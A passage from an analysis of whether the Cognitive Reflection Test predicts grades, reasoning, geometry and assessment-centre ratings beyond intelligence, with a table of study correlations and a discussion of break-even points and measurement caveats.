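| Salgado and colleagues, 100 students | Assessment centre | Wonderlic | .79 | .50 to .71 |
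| Salgado and colleagues, 605 students | Grades and exams | Wonderlic or Cattell's test | .65 | .50 to .71 |
| Rubio-Sánchez and colleagues | Geometry | Matrices | .54 | .50 to .71 |

The ranges in the last column are typical of tests that the grading scheme rates "good" or "fair", and the .77 is the estimate from the Italian study that used the same 16 questions. I estimated the correlation between intelligence and choices from Glöckner and Jekel's coefficients.

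Only the reasoning problems give clear evidence that the CRT predicts something beyond what intelligence explains. The evidence from geometry is weaker, with most of the likely range above the break-even point. The CRT also seemed to add something for the stock choices and the assessment centre, but intelligence could explain the entire link in both. For grades, the likely range includes the break-even point, so the CRT may or may not add anything.

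These figures are rough, especially in the smaller samples. Among the 100 students, a chance difference of .09 in the CRT's correlation with the ratings would move the break-even point to about .70 or .93. The calculation also assumes that the CRT and the intelligence test measure nothing in common except intelligence. The Wonderlic and the 16-question test both include problems with numbers, so some of the overlap that I've counted as intelligence may be arithmetic. The calculation could therefore miss a real contribution from the CRT, though that contribution might come from skill with numbers.
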